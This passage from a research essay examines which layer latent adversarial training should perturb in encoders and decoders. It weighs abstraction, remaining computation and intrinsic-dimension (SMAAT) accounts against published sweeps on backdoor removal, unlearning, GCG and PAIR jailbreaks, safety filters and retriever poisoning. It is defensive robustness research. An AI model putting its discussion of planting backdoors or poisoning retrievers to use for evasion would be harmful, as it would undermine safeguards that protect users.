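The embeddings did badly in the sweeps on unlearning and on personality statements, though the perturbation bounds may not have suited them. Li and colleagues and the paper on personality statements both used abstraction to explain their best layers. But this explanation allows the best layer to be any layer after the first few, so it can fit almost any result. To test it, researchers would have to locate the concept before running the sweep, for example by training a linear classifier on each layer's activations and finding the earliest layer where the classifier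 works well.

Even a successful prediction would only show that the two depths are correlated. A causal test would change the concept's depth while keeping the model the same. Researchers could plant a backdoor triggered by a single word in one copy of a model, and a backdoor triggered by the meaning of a whole sentence in another. If abstraction determines the best layer, that layer should be deeper in the second copy.

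A result from Abbas and colleagues complicates the prediction. LAT at layer 4 reorganized how Llama-2 represents refusal, although refusal was easiest to remove with a direction from layer 14. LAT can therefore change how a model represents a concept when applied well before the layer where that representation matters most.

### Remaining computation

The earlier a perturbation enters, the more layers can learn to cancel or ignore it. If this were the only factor, the embeddings would be the best place to perturb.

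If this explanation and abstraction both hold, the best layer is deep enough for the concept to exist and early enough for the model to correct the perturbation. This fits most of the decoder results, but without a measure of how much each factor matters, it would fit a peak at almost any middle layer.

When an early layer is perturbed, the extra layers after it can also help the adversary by amplifying the perturbation. Matching the initial attack loss across layers would remove this effect. If early layers still had an advantage, the more likely reason would be that more layers can learn a correction.

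Research on detecting adversarial inputs suggests that particular layers may matter more than the number of layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that many common input attacks leave early features mostly intact, then cause large shifts at only a few points in the network. If language models behave this way, perturbing any layer before such a point would let the layers that produce the shift learn to resist it. Robustness would then drop in steps, rather than steadily, as the perturbation moved deeper. The paper is about detection, so it doesn't test this prediction for LAT.

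*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* provides the closest thing to causal evidence. Corrections at late layers worked much less well against GCG than earlier ones, which shows that the location of the correction matters. Every version trained a correction at just one layer, so the results don't show whether correcting more layers is better.

Two other results suggest that having more layers after the perturbation is not always better. Sheshadri and colleagues got their best results with RMU when only one trained layer separated the perturbation from the loss, and perturbing one layer earlier made unlearning harder. Altinisik and colleagues improved BERT's robustness while training only its classification layer.

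A direct test would add the perturbation after layer 8 in every run and train adapters in the next 4, 12 or 24 layers, with ranks of 48, 16 and 8 respectively to keep the number of trainable parameters equal. If having more trainable layers to correct the perturbation helps, robustness should improve as the adapters cover more layers.

### On and off the data manifold

Altinisik and colleagues asked why ordinary adversarial training affects image classifiers and language models differently. It makes image classifiers much more robust but less accurate on clean images. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, robustness rises by about 40% and clean accuracy falls by about 8%. In encoder language models, robustness rises less, but clean accuracy stays the same or improves slightly. They explain both patterns by the shape of the data inside each model.

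The explanation appears in two versions of a paper that Altinisik posted in May 2024 and revised under a new title in May 2025.

The activations that ordinary texts produce at a layer may occupy a thin, curved region of a space with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, much like a crumpled sheet of paper in a room. The room has three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on the sheet, so the sheet is a manifold with an intrinsic dimension of 2.

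The activations that ordinary texts produce occupy a region called the manifold. An on-manifold perturbation moves an activation to another point in this region, while an off-manifold perturbation moves it outside. According to the manifold conjecture, training data constrain a model's behaviour only on the manifold, so a small step off it can have unpredictable effects. Training against off-manifold perturbations should therefore improve robustness, while training against on-manifold ones should work more like adding ordinary data and improve accuracy on clean text.

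Earlier research on images gives this idea some support. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes several studies, on synthetic data and small image collections, that found adversarial examples off the manifold. One of them treated on-manifold examples as ordinary generalization errors. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) argues theoretically that off-manifold attacks can become arbitrarily small as the gap between the dimensions of the space and the data grows. The result is for the $L_\infty$ norm, so it doesn't carry over directly to the $L_2$ bounds common in LAT.

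Casper and colleagues clipped perturbed activations to avoid unrealistic states, but if this explanation is right, some of those states are the most useful ones to train on.

It is also unclear how much intrinsic dimension can affect which layer is best. If data with intrinsic dimension $I$ lie in a space with $d$ coordinates, then on average about $I/d$ of a random perturbation's squared length lies along the data manifold. BERT's layers have 768 coordinates, so a random perturbation would be about 97% off-manifold at a layer with intrinsic dimension 20 and about 95% at a layer with intrinsic dimension 40. Intrinsic dimension can therefore make a large difference between layers only if the adversary's choice of direction depends on it much more strongly than a random choice would.

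### Estimating a layer's dimension

Altinisik and colleagues estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring activations. For each activation, they find the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest, and compute

$$\mu=\frac{r_2}{r_1}.$$

Suppose the points are spread evenly over a small region of dimension $I$. The number of points within a distance $r$ then grows as $r^I$. Given the distance to the second neighbour, the first is equally likely to be anywhere inside that radius, so

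$$P(r_2/r_1>\mu)=\mu^{-I},\qquad f(\mu)=I\mu^{-(I+1)}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $-\log P=I\log\mu$, a straight line through the origin with slope $I$. The two-nearest-neighbour method sorts the measured ratios, uses them to estimate $P$, and fits this line.

The median ratio is $2^{1/I}$. It is 2 for points along a curve, 1.41 on a surface, and 1.07 in ten dimensions, where the two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. The method needs only local distances, so it works on curved manifolds. But it doesn't locate the manifold, so it can't be used to check whether a particular attack leaves it.

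For that, Altinisik and colleagues use a flat approximation. They standardize the activations at layer $l$ and find the $k$ main directions in which those of ordinary texts vary, choosing $k$ so that these directions reconstruct the activations to a set accuracy. If the columns of $U_k$ are these directions, the part they can't reconstruct is

$$e_l(x)=\bar h_l(x)-U_kU_k^\top\bar h_l(x),$$

where $\bar h_l(x)$ is the standardized activation. A long $e_l$ for an attacked text suggests that the attack has moved it off the manifold.

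In BERT and RoBERTa, this error grew with depth and the estimated dimension fell. In three image models and three decoders (Llama-2-7b, Vicuna and Mistral-7b), the error fell with depth and the estimated dimension grew. The two measures agreed in most cases.

The measurements describe input attacks as they appear at each layer, whereas LAT creates a new perturbation at the layer itself. An input attack could be far off-manifold at layer 12 because earlier layers amplified it, and that distance wouldn't show how far off-manifold a perturbation optimized at layer 12 would be.

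The choice of token is another weakness. Altinisik and colleagues measured BERT and RoBERTa at the "CLS" token, which the classifier uses to make its prediction, and the decoders at the last token of the text. They note that these positions start with a specific value and only gradually come to represent the sentence. If many texts end with the same punctuation mark, a decoder's early-layer activations at that position will be similar, which may lower the estimated dimension. LAT usually perturbs every position in the prompt, and the other positions may have quite different dimensions.

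### Choosing the layer

The method that follows from this account is SMAAT (Scalable Manifold Aware Adversarial Training). It measures the dimension $I_l$ at each layer and chooses

$$l^*=\max\{l : I_l\le I_i\ \text{for every } i<l\}.$$

The rule chooses the deepest layer whose dimension is no higher than that of any earlier layer. If the dimensions were 20, 24, 18, 22, 18 and 25, layers 1, 3 and 5 would qualify, and the rule would choose layer 5. Choosing the deeper of two tied layers saves compute. The account concerns dimension relative to layer width, but the residual stream has the same width throughout a transformer, so dividing by width wouldn't change the ranking.

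The rule led to the last layer for BERT and RoBERTa. For the decoders it points to the first layer, and Altinisik and colleagues note that SMAAT at that layer is equivalent to standard adversarial training.

The rule would be very useful if it worked, because measuring dimension takes one pass over some ordinary text, while a sweep takes many training runs. It would also help a developer looking for a backdoor without knowing the trigger, since the measurement needs no examples of the failure.

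### Results in encoders

Altinisik and colleagues tested SMAAT against three attacks that replace words in the input. The table shows average accuracy under these attacks. FreeLB++ is a form of embedding-space adversarial training.

| | AG News (topics) | IMDB (film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard training | 34.2% | 8.7% | 8.0% |
| BERT, FreeLB++ | 47.1% | 32.6% | 10.6% |
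| BERT, SMAAT | 73.5% | 67.4% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa, standard training | 30.5% | 3.8% | 15.7% |
| RoBERTa, FreeLB++ | 55.8% | 18.1% | 39.9% |
| RoBERTa, SMAAT | 76.9% | 72.9% | 82.6% |

The reported gains of 8.6% to 28.8% for BERT are percentage-point margins over the best competing defence against each attack, so the improvement over standard training is much larger. SMAAT's clean accuracy stayed within about half a point of the standard models'. FreeLB++ had the best clean accuracy in four of the six cases, as the account predicts for perturbations at a layer with high dimension.

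They also compared layers directly, training BERT on Yelp with the perturbation at layer 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11 or 12. Each run used three PGD steps and five epochs. Robustness to TextFooler, one of the word-replacement attacks, rose with depth, while clean accuracy barely changed. They plot these results but don't list the scores.

This sweep may change the number of trained layers as well as the depth of the perturbation. In the main experiments, Altinisik and colleagues froze every layer before the perturbation. If they did the same here, the run at layer 0 trained the whole network and the run at layer 12 trained only the classification layer. The result would still be surprising, because robustness would have improved as the number of trainable weights fell.

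SMAAT also saves compute, but the two versions of the paper report different savings. In 2024, Altinisik and colleagues wrote that SMAAT needs 25–33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training. Altinisik's 2025 abstract gives a *reduction* of 25–33%, which would leave 67–75%. The 2024 version also reports training about three times as fast, which supports the larger saving.

### What a classification layer can learn

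In BERT, SMAAT perturbs the CLS vector just before the classification layer and trains only that layer. The rest of the network is frozen, so a given attacked text produces the same vector as before training. All of the improvement must come from how the classification layer uses that vector.

If this layer is linear and there are two classes, the inner maximization has an exact solution. Let $w$ be the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and $D$ the distance from the activation to the decision boundary, counted as positive on the correct side. Under an $L_2$ bound, the worst perturbation moves straight toward the boundary, and the loss becomes

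$$\log\big(1+e^{-\|w\|(D-\epsilon)}\big).$$

Training therefore favors a boundary that has each text on the correct side and at least $\epsilon$ away. Attacked texts that used to land just across the boundary may then stay on the correct side. This could make a classifier more robust even if no later layers learn to repair a disturbed state.

The formula also suggests that high classifier confidence may be weakening the attacks, which would make the model look more robust than it is. Once most texts are further than $\epsilon$ from the boundary, increasing $\|w\|$ keeps lowering the loss and makes the classifier more confident. The word-replacement attacks use changes in confidence to choose which words to replace, so they have little information to use if confidence is almost always 100%. Altinisik and colleagues trained the classification layer for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.1,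 which could produce very large weights. Running the attacks on the scores before conversion to probabilities would show how much this matters.

AdvGLUE's adversarial texts are written in advance, so misleading confidence scores from the classifier can't weaken the attack. On this benchmark, SMAAT scored 45.1% with BERT, compared with 42.5% for FreeLB++, which trains in embedding space, and 39.5% for standard training. With RoBERTa, the scores were 39.6%, 37.1% and 27.5%. SMAAT therefore led embedding-space training by about 2.5 points, compared with 21 to 65 points under word replacement. The tasks also differ, but the smaller lead on AdvGLUE is a good reason to treat the largest gains with caution.

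Two further experiments applied SMAAT to encoders used alongside chat models. Safety filters, for example, classify prompts as harmful or harmless. On the AdvBench dataset, GCG suffixes fooled the standard and FreeLB++ filters every time, while the SMAAT filters caught 97.5–100% of the attacked prompts. On the HH-RLHF dataset, SMAAT beat FreeLB++ by 62.8 points with RoBERTa, but only by 3.1 with BERT and 5.4 with the smaller DistilBERT.

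The other experiment used a retriever, which finds passages for a chat model to read. After an attacker added 50 misleading passages to the collection, 85.7% of searches with SMAAT returned none of them in the top ten, compared with 51.7% for FreeLB++ and 26.1% for the standard model. FreeLB++ again did best on clean data.

### Results in decoders

Altinisik and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b to classify film reviews and found that adversarial training at the last layer gave about the same robustness as standard training. In encoders, adversarial training at the last layer had given more robustness than standard training. Dimension falls with depth in the encoders and rises in the decoders, so this difference is better evidence for the explanation based on dimension than a trend in a single model would be.

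It still isn't causal evidence, because encoders and decoders differ in other ways. For example, the Llama-2 experiment trained LoRA adapters, while the main BERT experiments trained a classification layer on a frozen network. A decoder's last layer could also be a poor place to perturb because little computation remains after it.

Altinisik's 2025 conference slides include layer-by-layer training results for Llama-2, BERT and an image model. According to the slides, the pattern is better robustness at layers with lower dimension and better generalization at layers with higher dimension. These results extend the comparison beyond the first and last layers, but dimension and depth still change together within each model.

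### Predictions compared with the sweeps

The table below compares the three explanations with published results. Entries for models whose dimension Altinisik and colleagues didn't measure are based on the assumption that these models follow the trend found in others of the same type.

| Model and task | Result | Abstraction | Remaining computation | Low dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, business reviews | Last layer best | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
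| DeBERTa, descriptions of injury | Layer 3 of 24 best | Unclear | Mostly fits | Conflicts |
| Llama-2 and Mistral, backdoors | Layers 9–12 of 32 most reliable | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Llama-3, unlearning | Shallow layers best, but not the embeddings | Fits | Fits except at the embeddings | Fits except at the embeddings |
| Llama-2, unlearning | Layer 10 of 32 best | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
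| Qwen3, personality statements | Layers 8–16 of 36 best | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Llama-2, film reviews | Last layer no better than standard training | Unclear | Fits | Fits |

The abstraction account does well in this table partly because its prediction is the vaguest. The dimension account has more conflicts, but it is also easier to contradict because it specifies a layer in advance.

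The explanation based on dimension may not conflict with the DeBERTa result. Altinisik and colleagues measured only two encoders, and DeBERTa's dimension could follow a different pattern. Measuring it on Casper and colleagues' injury dataset would take little compute. If the dimension turned out to be lowest near layer 3, the DeBERTa result would strongly support the explanation.

The experiments also differ in almost every way. The relative bound in the DeBERTa sweep may have favoured early layers. SMAAT perturbed only the CLS vector, with a radius chosen for each model and dataset, and was tested against automatic word replacement instead of trojans and human-written attacks. Moving a classifier's cut-off can also raise its accuracy under attack without changing its ROC-AUC, so some improvements at the last layer might not have shown up in the DeBERTa sweep.

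The decoder results are harder to reconcile with this account. The first layer should work best, but deeper layers worked better in the backdoor, unlearning and personality experiments. Poorly matched perturbation sizes could weaken all of this evidence. A decoder sweep with a relative bound on perturbation size would show whether the early layers still do badly.

Altinisik and colleagues found that attacked prompts in Llama-2 and Vicuna were furthest off-manifold slightly after the first layer, so the best layer could also be slightly after the first. This might be consistent with the shallow layers that Yuan and colleagues preferred for unlearning, but it is less likely to explain a best layer a third of the way through the model.

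The manifold conjecture may not apply to the backdoor results. It concerns states for which training never determined the model's behaviour, but a backdoored model saw its trigger many times in training and learned its response. The developer's clean texts don't produce the states that the trigger does, but the attacker's training data did. So there is no particular reason to expect backdoor removal to work best at the layer where perturbations most easily leave the manifold.

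A similar distinction applies to jailbreaks. GCG's nonsense strings probably produce unusual activations, while PAIR's fluent requests may produce activations close to the manifold. If so, the dimension account should predict the best layer better for GCG than for PAIR. Testing this would require a sweep that reports the two attacks separately.

Dimension doesn't always rise steadily in decoders, either. In other measurements, it has often peaked in the middle layers and then fallen. If it fell below its starting value near the output, following the rule would mean perturbing a layer there, even though perturbing late layers in decoders has generally worked poorly. A middle peak would also make the explanations easier to tell apart, because the best layers in several sweeps could then be those with the *highest* dimension.

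### Changing the direction instead of the layer

A layer sweep can't isolate the effect of dimension, because abstraction and the amount of remaining computation also change from layer to layer. A better test would keep the perturbation at one layer and restrict its direction. One adversary could move activations only along the main directions in which they vary across ordinary texts, and another only along the remaining directions, with the radii chosen to give the same initial attack loss.

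If this explanation is right, training against the second adversary should produce a more robust model, and training against the first should preserve more of the model's general ability. Repeating the test at several layers would show whether the layers differ less once the adversary's directions are controlled.

Sheshadri and colleagues came close to this test with the Harry Potter run whose bound favoured directions of high natural variation. That run produced weaker unlearning and a smaller loss of general ability, as the account would predict for a more on-manifold adversary. But the run also used low-rank adapters, which could have caused both results by limiting how much the weights changed. Training the same adapters under both bounds would separate the two explanations.
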